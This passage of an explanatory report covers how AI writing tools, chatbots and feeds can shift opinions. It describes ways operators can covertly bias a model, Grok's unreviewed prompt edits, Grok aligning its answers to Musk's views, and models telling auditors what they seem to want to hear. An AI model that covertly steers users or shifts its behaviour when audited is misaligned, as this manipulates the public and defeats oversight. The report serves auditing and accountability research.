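The simulations use one AI with a fixed bias for 100 steps. In practice, companies replace their models every few months, and people use models from different companies. In the example above, the average opinion starts at 0.5. If half of all messages went through an AI with ν = 0.8 and half through an equally strong one with ν = 0.2, the average shift would be zero. A lasting shift therefore requires models that lean the same way. All nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues audited did so on feminism, gun control and the death penalty, so switching to a new model might not change much on those topics.

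A steady bias seems to be a good description of how language models behave among themselves. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) tried to predict how connected models' stated opinions would change as they influenced each other, and found that a bias term was critical for accurate predictions. But these networks included no people, who may well resist a bias that models don't.

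The adopters are also unrealistic, because they put every post through the AI and accept whatever comes back, however strongly they feel about the topic. If a random 60% of people used the AI instead of everyone, the straight-line formula would give a shift of about 0.037 at λ = 0.3, instead of 0.057. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tried a version in which people with strong opinions used the AI less, and people became less stubborn as their friends' posts moved away from their own starting opinion. The first change made the long-run shift larger and the second made it smaller. Both results are the opposite of what the basic formula suggests, and Tsirtsis and colleagues don't explain them, so it's hard to know how the main results would change if users behaved more naturally.

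The simulations also leave out election campaigns, newspapers and news events, which could counter the AI's influence. A campaign that pulled opinion the other way with equal force at every step would cancel the AI's effect. But its organisers would first have to notice that effect, and they would see only posts by apparently sincere people who had come to favour the other side slightly more.

The shift also depends on the shape of the network. In simulations from *Graphical analysis of agent-based opinion formation models*, opinions changed less on networks where a few people have very many connections than on other kinds. Social media has many such people, so the balanced formula may overstate the shift there. The size of the shift would presumably also depend a lot on whether those few people used the AI.

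Researchers disagree about how far to trust models of this kind. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, complained that most lacked empirical support and were therefore "mere metaphors" for what they were meant to explain. Friedkin and Johnsen's model has a better record than most. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, report that experiments have validated it for small and medium-sized groups, and according to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Bullo regard it as the only model supported by a consistent series of human experiments. But Tsirtsis and colleagues have no field data on the AI step, which matters most here. They measured how a model changes posts, but not how the edited posts affect a network of readers over months. The multipliers are therefore best treated as conditional.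 Small biases can add up to something several times larger if people are easily swayed, keep using the tools and use models that lean the same way. If people are as stubborn as they were in the estimation experiments, most of the bias does not carry through to their opinions.

### When the groups change and the opinions don't

The formula for the long-run shift doesn't contain W, so who talks to whom doesn't affect the average opinion as long as influence is balanced. It does affect whether people ever hear the other side, and an AI can alter that without changing anyone's mind.

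Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested this with 711 Americans in 80 online sessions. In each session, 6 to 15 people discussed a controversial topic in small chat groups over four three-minute rounds. After each round, they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. Some participants had no AI. Others saw a suggested message from GPT-4o whenever somebody in their group posted, and could send it, edit it or ignore it.

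The suggestions came in two versions. For the "individual" version, the prompt instructed the model to reinforce the participant's stance "even if it is divisive". For the "relational" version, the model also received the other group members' stances, with instructions to acknowledge their points and look for common ground while staying consistent with the participant's view.

Huq and colleagues measured segregation as the correlation between the stances of people in the same group. A value of 1 would mean people talked only to those who agreed with them, and 0 would mean the groups were as mixed as chance would make them. With no AI, segregation stayed level or rose slightly. With relational suggestions, it fell by 0.135, a significant difference. Individual suggestions had no significant effect on this measure, but the groups' average stances moved apart faster than without AI.

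Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stance, so the groups became more mixed through people moving between them. AI didn't affect how likely people were to switch groups, but it did affect which groups they joined. Huq and colleagues think tone explains this. Without AI, people's messages became less positive as others in their group disagreed with them more, and relational suggestions largely prevented this decline. Groups that exchanged many positive messages then tended to become more diverse. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the type of suggestion but not the tone of the conversation.

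Advice alone did not have the same effect. The last 154 participants, in May 2026, saw a standing instruction to acknowledge others' points and be cooperative, but got no suggested messages. They wrote a little more positively, but segregation did not change.

The AI's influence also didn't depend on everyone using it. A quarter of the people who had relational suggestions never sent one, yet 37% of all messages in that condition came from the AI, because those who relied on it most also tended to post more. The Twitter simulations leave out this effect, because adopters in them are no more active than other users. If heavy AI users also post the most on real platforms, a minority of adopters could have disproportionate influence.

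The participants were strangers who chatted for a few minutes and could freely leave a group, unlike members of a family or an office. Huq and colleagues add that less segregation isn't always better, for example when it keeps people in conversation with someone who harasses them. Still, the experiment shows that an AI between people doesn't have to drive them apart. Both versions ran on the same model, but the researchers' prompts led one to mix the groups and the other to push them further apart.

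## Who can choose the direction of a bias, and how?

An operator can edit a prompt as Huq and colleagues did, but for a product that millions of people use. The operator can also set the direction of a bias in other ways, most of which take more work and are harder to spot from outside.

### The means

The system prompt is the easiest to change because it is only text. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system prompt can change a model's political answers. They asked seven leading models to agree or disagree with 70 political statements. They tested each model with twelve system prompts describing political personas, from moderate to extreme, and once more with no persona, then repeated every test ten times for a total of 63,700 answers. The choice of prompt explained about 88% of the variation on economic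 questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the first two figures are high partly because they wrote the prompts to span the political spectrum. They also cite an audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions. In that audit, the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation. So models differ when the prompt doesn't push them toward a political position, but a strongly worded prompt can outweigh those differences.

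An operator can also redirect a model's bias when the model is editing posts rather than answering a questionnaire. When Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated their rewriting test with ideological viewpoints added to the system prompt, the biases shifted in the expected directions. The models' bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the added viewpoint became more conservative. Telling the models to keep the writer's meaning had not removed the bias, so an operator may find it easier to redirect a bias than to remove it.

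A second method is to have the model write several drafts and deliver only one. Röttger and colleagues did this to make paragraphs less extreme, but an operator could pick the draft most favorable to a particular policy in the same way. No single message would look suspicious, because the model might have written it without any selection, and the system prompt would contain nothing unusual.

The operator or its supplier can also change the model itself. Either can give raters new guidelines, so that the reward model scores different answers highly, or train the model further on examples that lean the desired way. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite researchers who controlled models' opinions through further training, and others who did so by adjusting a model's internal activity as it ran. A critic could not find a bias introduced in training by reading the prompt.

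An operator can also use placement and defaults to choose whose messages the model processes. It could offer a "make this friendlier" button under some posts and not others, or turn summaries on by default in one country. Users who have the button can't see who lacks it.

The table compares these methods. The times and numbers of people are rough estimates, and they would vary between companies.

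| Means | Time to take effect | Who has to take part | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | One person, if nobody enforces review | A line of text and its edit history |
| Choice among drafts | Days to weeks | A few engineers | Scoring code, but nothing in the prompt |
| Reward model | Weeks or longer | Engineers, plus raters who needn't know the aim | Rating guidelines and the ratings |
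| Further training | Days to months | A training team | Training examples and a changed model |
| Placement and defaults | One software update | Product managers and engineers | A visible feature, but no public record of who gets it |

### One guideline on X

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a real product, the "Explain this post" button on the social network X. Readers can click it to get background on somebody else's post from Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Like Gmail's summaries, the button works at the reader's end. X had published the instructions that Grok receives, so the researchers could run them themselves.

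They used Twitter posts about abortion that were still online, at most one per account. This left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok explained each post five times through xAI's programming interface, with web and X search switched on. Each explanation had three bullet points, which gave 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled every claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

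When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its stance and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported its stance and only 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues define the support bias as the difference between two probabilities:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

Grok scored 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38), meaning it backed up pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. An even-handed assistant would score zero, even if it agreed with nearly everyone. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts more often than pro-life ones, by a small but statistically significant margin (0.04 on a similar measure).

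To find the cause, Tsirtsis and colleagues removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The first, which asks for relevant context, made claims more neutral, while the fourth, which asks for scientific evidence, made them less neutral. The third reads, "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." Adding it to the other three produced many more pro-life claims and fewer of both other kinds. It accounted for 0.20 of the support bias, and without it neither bias was statistically significant.

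The guideline doesn't mention abortion and even includes an instruction to be objective. Whoever wrote it may never have thought about how it would affect posts on the subject. An operator who wanted a particular bias could run a test like this one and keep whichever wording produced it, since reading the prompt wouldn't reliably reveal its effect.

The audit covers only one topic, and the posts date from 2016. Another weakness is that it relies on a model as judge. The judge's instructions contained five sample arguments against abortion, but two were the same sentence. If GPT-5.4 tended to detect pro-life arguments where there were none, the 0.24 could be too high. The effect of the third guideline is harder to dismiss, because the same judge labelled claims about the same posts with and without it. But the audit used only 78 posts, so finding no significant bias after the guideline was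 removed doesn't prove that none remained.

The researchers also reconstructed the feature rather than observing it on X, where Grok might receive other information about the reader or the conversation. They did not measure whether what Grok wrote changed any reader's mind.

### An edit at 3:15 in the morning

In May 2025 a change to Grok's prompt had a much cruder effect. X users can tag Grok in a public thread to ask it a question. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

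xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". According to its statement, an employee had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company has a review process for such changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", as xAI put it in the statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes. The replies seemed to have stopped by Thursday, 15 May, and xAI published its explanation late that day. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review.

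In a similar case in February, someone instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made that change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company is the public's only source for who made either edit and why.

Golbeck thought someone had hard-coded the South Africa answer and accidentally made it come up far too often. People noticed the edit because of that mistake, if she was right. If Grok had given the answer only when users asked about South Africa, many of them would probably have taken it for an ordinary one.

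### Who could use these means

The operator is the most obvious party to choose the direction of a bias, because it writes the prompt and decides where the feature appears. A company that supplies the model could also choose a direction through training, which the operator doesn't always control.

An owner can choose the direction of bias for a whole company. PolitiFact reports that programmers directed by Musk worked to remove "woke ideology" from Grok's replies. An owner's views can also reach users without anyone ordering it. In a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI admitted that Grok 4 sometimes answered "What do you think?" by searching for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI responded by changing the prompts.

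The May incident suggests that a single employee can do it too, at least for a day and at a company with weak controls. Retraining a model in secret would be much harder for one person, because it takes computing power and colleagues would probably notice.

Governments can put pressure on the company instead of changing the model themselves. In July 2025, after Grok posted vulgar insults about Turkey's President Erdoğan, the Ankara public prosecutor sought restrictions under the country's internet law. A criminal court then ordered the telecommunications authority to enforce a ban on Grok, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. The court was reacting to existing posts and did not dictate what Grok should write. But such an order gives a company that wants to keep its Turkish users a reason to avoid anything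 else that might offend the courts there, and adding a line to the system prompt is an easy way to do that. A government could also ask for such a change privately, and the public might then see neither the request nor the new line.

An intruder with a stolen employee account might be able to do whatever that employee could, though none of the Grok incidents is known to have involved such an intruder. Outsiders can also influence a model by prompting it. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). But manipulating a model through its conversations normally affects only those conversations, while changing the system prompt can affect everyone's.

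### What outsiders can detect

The simplest check is to read the prompt, if the company publishes it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that, of seven AI developers reviewed in July 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts for their own services. Anthropic's prompts covered its website and mobile apps, but not its programming interface. OpenAI and Google published none for their most advanced systems.

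A published prompt may be incomplete. xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 to an update in the code that feeds the bot, and quoted an instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates.

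Outsiders can look for changes without seeing the prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, ask a model the same open questions on two occasions, collecting several answers to each question. They turn the answers into lists of numbers, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with posts, and measure how similar the average lists from the two occasions are. Then they repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two batches. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as far apart as the real ones, the test reports a change.

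In trials where Kröger and Barkett had secretly altered some of the prompts, the test was right 95% to 100% of the time. It worked even when the new prompt told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention the belief, and the questions were only about politics in general. It also detected a conservative Christian slant they had added to Grok 4's long, published prompt.

The test is so sensitive that even a typing error in a prompt can trigger it. It doesn't show which way the answers have moved, or whether the movement matters. It also needs an unbiased baseline for comparison, so it would miss a bias that was present from the start. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to prompts, and they warn that changes made through training, or through the documents a model looks up, may be harder to isolate.

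Paired tests can find the direction of a bias without an earlier baseline. The auditor submits comparable texts from both sides of an issue and checks whether the model treats them alike, as in the Grok audit. But the model may treat an auditor differently from other people. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) finds that models adjust their political answers to who seems to be asking, and that a standard audit question suggests a particular kind of person.

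Personalisation makes this worse. Bućan and colleagues note that a system can build a steering profile from a user's past sessions, without anyone writing it. The tenant and her landlord could then request the same rewrite and get versions biased in different directions, while an auditor with a new account gets yet another version. A realistic audit would need accounts with long histories, or volunteers willing to share their drafts and the model's rewrites.

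Private messages are harder still to audit. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. A writing tool can still steer the text before the sender's device scrambles it, but researchers can't collect readable messages in transit to look for a pattern. Even with those messages, they would lack the original drafts. Similarly, Apple's arrangement against storing users' data may leave investigators with no record to examine, whatever their legal powers.

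Grok's remarks about South Africa were easy to catch because it posted them in public, where users could compare them within hours. If someone made a similar edit to an email assistant, each user would see one odd sentence in a private draft and would probably delete it without further thought.

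## What have experiments shown about platforms steering feelings, votes and opinions?

Researchers have had longer to test how feeds and search engines influence people in everyday use, because these systems were choosing what people read long before AI began rewriting emails. In the best experiments, a platform or an outside team changed what some real users saw and compared them with similar users who saw the usual version. Most of the effects were small, and some were too small to detect.

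### Emotional words on Facebook

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from its News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that users see when they open the site. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported the results for 689,003 people. A program left out some posts containing a positive word for one group and some containing a negative word for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Two control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

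The program then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. When users saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of everything they wrote, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06 points. A drop of 0.1 points is one fewer positive word in every thousand words written. The average participant wrote fewer than 200 words that week and would need five or six weeks to write a thousand.

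Researchers often compare effects by dividing them by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small. The effects here ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. Kramer and his co-authors argued that even an effect of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013.

It is less clear whether users' feelings changed, because the researchers didn't ask them how they felt. People who see fewer cheerful posts have fewer chances to reply cheerfully, whatever their mood. Kramer and his co-authors argue that the effect wasn't simple mimicry, since hiding positive posts also made people use more negative words. But such effects on words of the opposite emotion were weaker than those on words of the same emotion.

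The study is better known for the dispute over consent. Facebook hadn't asked the participants, and the paper argued that they had consented by accepting the site's data policy when they joined. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics programme didn't cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, agreed that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on human research, but he was concerned that the data collection might not have met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The original paper described the experiment as one of the tests that Facebook continually ran on its ranking algorithm.

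### A reminder to vote

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a reminder to vote at the top of about 60 million adults' feeds. The reminder had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. About 611,000 other users got the same reminder without the faces, and about 613,000 got nothing. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to avoid relying on people's own claims about whether they voted.

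Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder with faces than among those who saw no reminder. The version without faces had no effect on turnout.

Bond and colleagues tested whether the effect spread by comparing the friends of people who had received the reminder with the friends of people in the control group. Each close friend who had received it made a person 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote, while other friends made no difference. Friends counted as close if they were in the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook. The average user had about ten close friends, so the small effects added up. Bond and colleagues estimate that the reminder brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends, together 0.14% of the voting-age population.

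Both figures are uncertain. Given the margin of error on the 0.39 points, the reminder could have produced anywhere from about 9,000 to 110,000 direct votes. Bond and colleagues checked the effect on friends by randomly reshuffling who had received the reminder, and 95% of the reshuffles gave an effect per friend between −0.181 and 0.174. The observed effect of 0.224 is not far outside that range, and multiplying it by ten friends and millions of users also multiplies any error in it. The totals could also be too low, because they assume no effect on users who couldn't be matched to a voting record.

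Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election with 15 million matched users. They expected a smaller effect because campaigns already send people many reminders in presidential years. Turnout was 74.08% with the messages and 73.91% without them, a gap that could be due to chance. After they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimated effect rose to 0.24 percentage points and became statistically significant. They estimated that the messages produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. The direct total was higher than in 2010, despite the smaller effect, because Facebook had more users.

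### Search results and undecided voters

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports much larger effects from five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Search rankings that favoured one candidate shifted voters' preferences by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

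Epstein and Robertson then worked out how close an election would have to be for biased rankings to decide it. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided, go online, and would otherwise split evenly. If the rankings win over one in five of those leaning towards the disfavoured candidate, 1% of all voters switch sides. That changes the gap between the candidates by two points, which could reverse the result of any election with a smaller margin.

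Epstein later made a much stronger claim in an article for ProMarket, writing that Google had "likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections for several years. He also attached the 2015 paper to *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

The experiments show that people are susceptible to biased rankings. To show that Google's rankings sway real elections, one would also have to show that they consistently favour one candidate, that undecided voters rely on them despite also having the news, advertisements and their families, and that the effect lasts until those voters cast their ballots. Even then, if the rankings favoured the winner of a close election, that candidate might have won without them.

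Effects also tend to look larger in a laboratory. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a laboratory study from March 2026, found that repeated reminders on a social media platform could raise people's intention to vote by 14.9%. The paper notes that field studies find smaller effects, and suggests that better control in the laboratory and the use of social pressure could explain the difference. It still estimates that such reminders could bring out 2 to 3 million extra voters in a US national election, roughly ten times what Jones and colleagues estimated for 2012, even counting the effect on friends. Several reminders may well work better than one, but people who intend to vote don't always vote. The 20% shift in the search experiments would probably shrink outside the laboratory too, but those experiments don't show by how much.

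### Three months on Facebook in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments on consenting users. In one, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), they altered the feeds of some of the 23,377 users in the sample for three months, starting in late September. They pushed down all content from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning. Such content fell to 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

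This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers chose in advance, including hostility to the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The result was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, showed some users the newest posts first instead of posts ranked by the algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that cutting the number of reshared posts didn't change attitudes either.

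It's not clear how far these results apply outside those three months. By late September of an election year, most people have picked a side and hear about politics from many sources, so a feed may influence them less than it would in a quiet year or on a new issue. The participants had also used the platforms before the experiments began, perhaps for years, and three months may be too short to undo any effects of that use.

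Meta's involvement is another possible worry. Under the project's terms, Meta couldn't block publication, and the academics took no money from it and had the final say on the analysis. But a platform can still change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers.

### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether switching an algorithm on has a different effect from switching it off. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them.

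People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. None of these attitudes changed among people who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility to the other party.

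Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users about 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, and turning it off doesn't undo those follows, so the activists' posts would still appear in the chronological feed.

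This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect from a chronological feed. It is a weaker explanation for the results of Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, which pushed down posts from like-minded accounts even if the user had chosen to follow them. People saw less from those accounts, and their attitudes didn't change. But they still saw about two-thirds of that content, and a reduction may not be enough to undo persuasion that has already happened.

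The main weakness of the X study is that people had chosen their original feed themselves. The researchers couldn't fully rule out that users who opt for a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm from those who never touch the setting. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. It is also unclear whether anyone intended the algorithm to favour one side. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the feed algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners.

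### Turning hostility up and down

Another experiment on X used a language model to rerank feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign. The participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and used the model to score each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days, then for a week it either moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed or added more such posts.

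Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw hostile content less often for a week ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, and those who saw it more often ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each of these shifts to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. But both shifts are only just statistically significant. The final survey also took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the shifts lasted. People reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but not in the final survey.

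About 74% of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X. According to Northeastern Global News, the researchers avoided removing posts because that might have raised concerns about censorship.

Gauthier and colleagues, whose study ran much longer, found no effect on hostility to the other party. The most likely reason for the difference is that Piccardi and colleagues selected posts specifically for their hostility, whereas X's algorithm promotes many kinds of engaging content, including entertainment. An operator aiming for a particular effect may therefore get more of it than one only trying to keep people scrolling.

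### Small averages and large numbers

An effect size measures how much the average person changes, but the number of people affected also depends on how many the system reaches. About four in every thousand people who received the 2010 reminder voted when they otherwise wouldn't have. You could hardly predict whether someone voted from whether they saw the reminder, yet it may have brought out tens of thousands of people.

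Whether those votes change a result depends on how they split between the candidates. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If a reminder raises turnout by 0.39 points, sending it to about 138,000 people would produce 537 extra voters, but they would all have to support the same candidate. If they split 60 to 40, the same advantage would require about 690,000 recipients. A platform could get a lopsided split by showing the reminder only to people who probably favour one side. Facebook had the means to do this in 2020, since it had an internal classifier, which Nyhan and colleagues used, that estimated the political leaning of adult users in the United States.

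A similar calculation applies to opinions. Suppose that people's views on some question follow a bell curve and that the dividing line between the two sides runs through the middle. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations, the size of the largest effect in the emotion experiment, would carry about 0.8% of people across the line, or about 1.8 million of the 231 million people who used Facebook each month in the United States in late 2020. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect in a sample of 23,377, but they could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They could easily have missed a shift of 0.02, though their results don't show that one occurred.

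### From choosing posts to changing words

Some AI intermediaries act much like a feed. When Gmail ranks emails or chooses which parts of a thread to summarize, it selects from what people wrote, and the feed experiments are a reasonable guide to how that might work. Rewriting differs from what Facebook did in its emotion experiment, which left every visible post in the friend's own words. The experiment also left direct messages alone, and users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages. But if an AI softens the tenant's email about her boiler, her landlord has no original to look up.

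A feed can also only promote what people have already posted. X's algorithm could show users more conservative posts only because people had written them. A rewriting tool can add an opinion that neither the sender nor the reader has expressed, and present it as the words of someone the reader trusts.

The 2010 voting reminder worked only when it showed friends' faces, and its effect spread only through close friends. Email and private messages come mostly from people we know, while feeds are full of strangers, so a small change to a message might have more influence than a small change to a feed. But Bond and colleagues suspect that some of the influence they measured came from friends talking face to face. If so, editing messages between friends would matter less.

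Piccardi's participants also saw an average of 158 posts a day, far more than the personal messages most people write or receive. Feed users rarely know what they have missed, whereas writers can correct a rewrite before sending it, though those in Röttger and colleagues' study seldom did.

Unlike the studies of biased writing assistants, the feed experiments did not test what happens when people adopt altered words as their own. Rewriting could therefore have larger or smaller effects than those measured in the feed experiments.

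The lasting effect on X came from the accounts people had started to follow. A rewriting tool creates no such list, and it stops changing the tenant's emails as soon as she turns it off. But if the tool changed whom she keeps in touch with, that change could last. LinkedIn has experimented with people's connections by varying the contacts it suggests.

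## Can these systems influence who talks to whom?

LinkedIn and Facebook have a "People You May Know" feature that suggests new connections to users. It can start a relationship that would otherwise never have begun, without changing anyone's messages. Email software can influence existing relationships by choosing whose message a user sees first or by offering a reply. The evidence is much stronger for new connections, because LinkedIn has randomly varied its suggestions for millions of members.

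### How contact suggestions work

A network with a million members has about 500 billion possible pairs, too many to score one by one, so the system first collects a smaller set of candidates. In slides presented at QCon (2018), a software conference, LinkedIn's engineers start with friends of friends, on the intuition that these people probably know each other. Facebook also looks in the user's groups, according to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*. LinkedIn adds contacts from members' imported email and phone address books, according to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*. Meta's signals include whether the suggested person has uploaded the user's contact details, so an upload can affect people who never uploaded anything.

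Next, the system estimates how likely the user is to send an invitation and how likely the other person is to accept it. If Ana has a 20% chance of inviting Dev, and Dev would accept half the time, the chance of a new connection is 10%. The system shows the candidates with the highest scores first. At the time of its experiments, LinkedIn also predicted how much two people would interact once connected, and gave each prediction a weight. Its engineers could reorder everyone's suggestions at once by changing the weights.

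Mutual friends matter a great deal in these scores. Suppose Ana is friends with Ben and Carla. Both are friends with Dev, and Carla is also friends with Eve. Dev has two friends in common with Ana and Eve has one, so a system that counts mutual friends ranks Dev first. If Ana and Dev connect, they close two triangles (groups of three people who are all friends), one with Ben and one with Carla. Farid might get on better with Ana than Dev or Eve would, but he shares no friends with her, so he never becomes a candidate.

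The new connection also lets Dev be suggested to more people. Gus knows only Ana, so Dev used to be too distant to appear in Gus's suggestions. Now Dev is a friend of a friend and can appear there, while Eve still can't. In this way, people who already have many friends tend to gain more.

A different score can reverse the order if Dev also has 97 friends whom Ana doesn't know. The system could divide the number of mutual friends by the number of different people Ana and the other person know between them. Dev then scores 2/100, or 0.02, and Eve scores 1/3, or 0.33, so Eve comes first. Meta lists a ratio of this kind among its signals, but it also lists how many friend requests a person has accepted, which probably favours people who are already popular. By its own account in VentureBeat, LinkedIn audited its feature and made changes to "level the playing field" for members with fewer connections.

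### Sorting people by opinion

A system can suggest mostly people who agree with a user without using any data on their opinions. In a hypothetical population split evenly on gun control, 80% of each person's friends share that person's view. A random stranger has a 50% chance of agreeing with Ana, a member of this population. Someone who has one friend in common with her has a 68% chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If friendships depend only on opinion, the chance rises to 82% with two mutual friends and 91% with three. A list ranked by mutual friends could therefore be more one-sided than Ana's existing friends. Real friendships also depend on families, schools and workplaces, so mutual friends probably predict opinion less well than in this example.

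An operator could also directly favour connections between people who agree. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, a paper from 2021, defines a recommendation score with an adjustable number, γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the more likely the system is to recommend people with similar opinions to each other. The model shows how an operator could sort people by opinion, but it doesn't measure how much any company does this.

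### LinkedIn's experiments

Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of its People You May Know feature. Some versions led members to form more connections with people they had little in common with, and others led to fewer. The first wave, in 2015, covered more than 4 million members, who made over 19 million new connections. The second, in 2019, covered more than 16 million members and about 2 billion new connections.

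Karthik Rajkumar, a researcher at LinkedIn, and four co-authors used these experiments to test a famous idea in sociology, the "strength of weak ties". The idea is that acquaintances help people find work more than close friends do, because close friends tend to know about the same openings. The results appeared in the journal *Science* in September 2022.

They measured the strength of a connection in two ways, by the number of messages the two people exchanged and by the share of their contacts they had in common, which they calculated with almost the same ratio as in Ana's example. They counted a connection as leading to a job if one person joined the other's company at least a year after the other had joined and at least a year after the two had connected.

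People who are looking for work may also seek out different contacts, so simply comparing members with different kinds of connections would be misleading. The random assignment solves this problem. Members in one version formed more weak ties than members in another only because LinkedIn had changed their suggestions, so a later difference in jobs can be traced to those suggestions. With this method, which economists call instrumental variables, weaker ties appeared more useful, whereas the simple comparison had favoured strong ones.

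The chance that a new connection led to a job rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten, then fell, so by this measure moderately weak ties were more useful than the weakest ones. According to a New York Times report on the study, carried by NZ Herald, people who had received more suggestions of moderately weak contacts were twice as likely to get jobs at those contacts' companies as people who had received more suggestions of strong ones. When the researchers measured strength by messages instead of mutual contacts, the weakest ties were the most useful.

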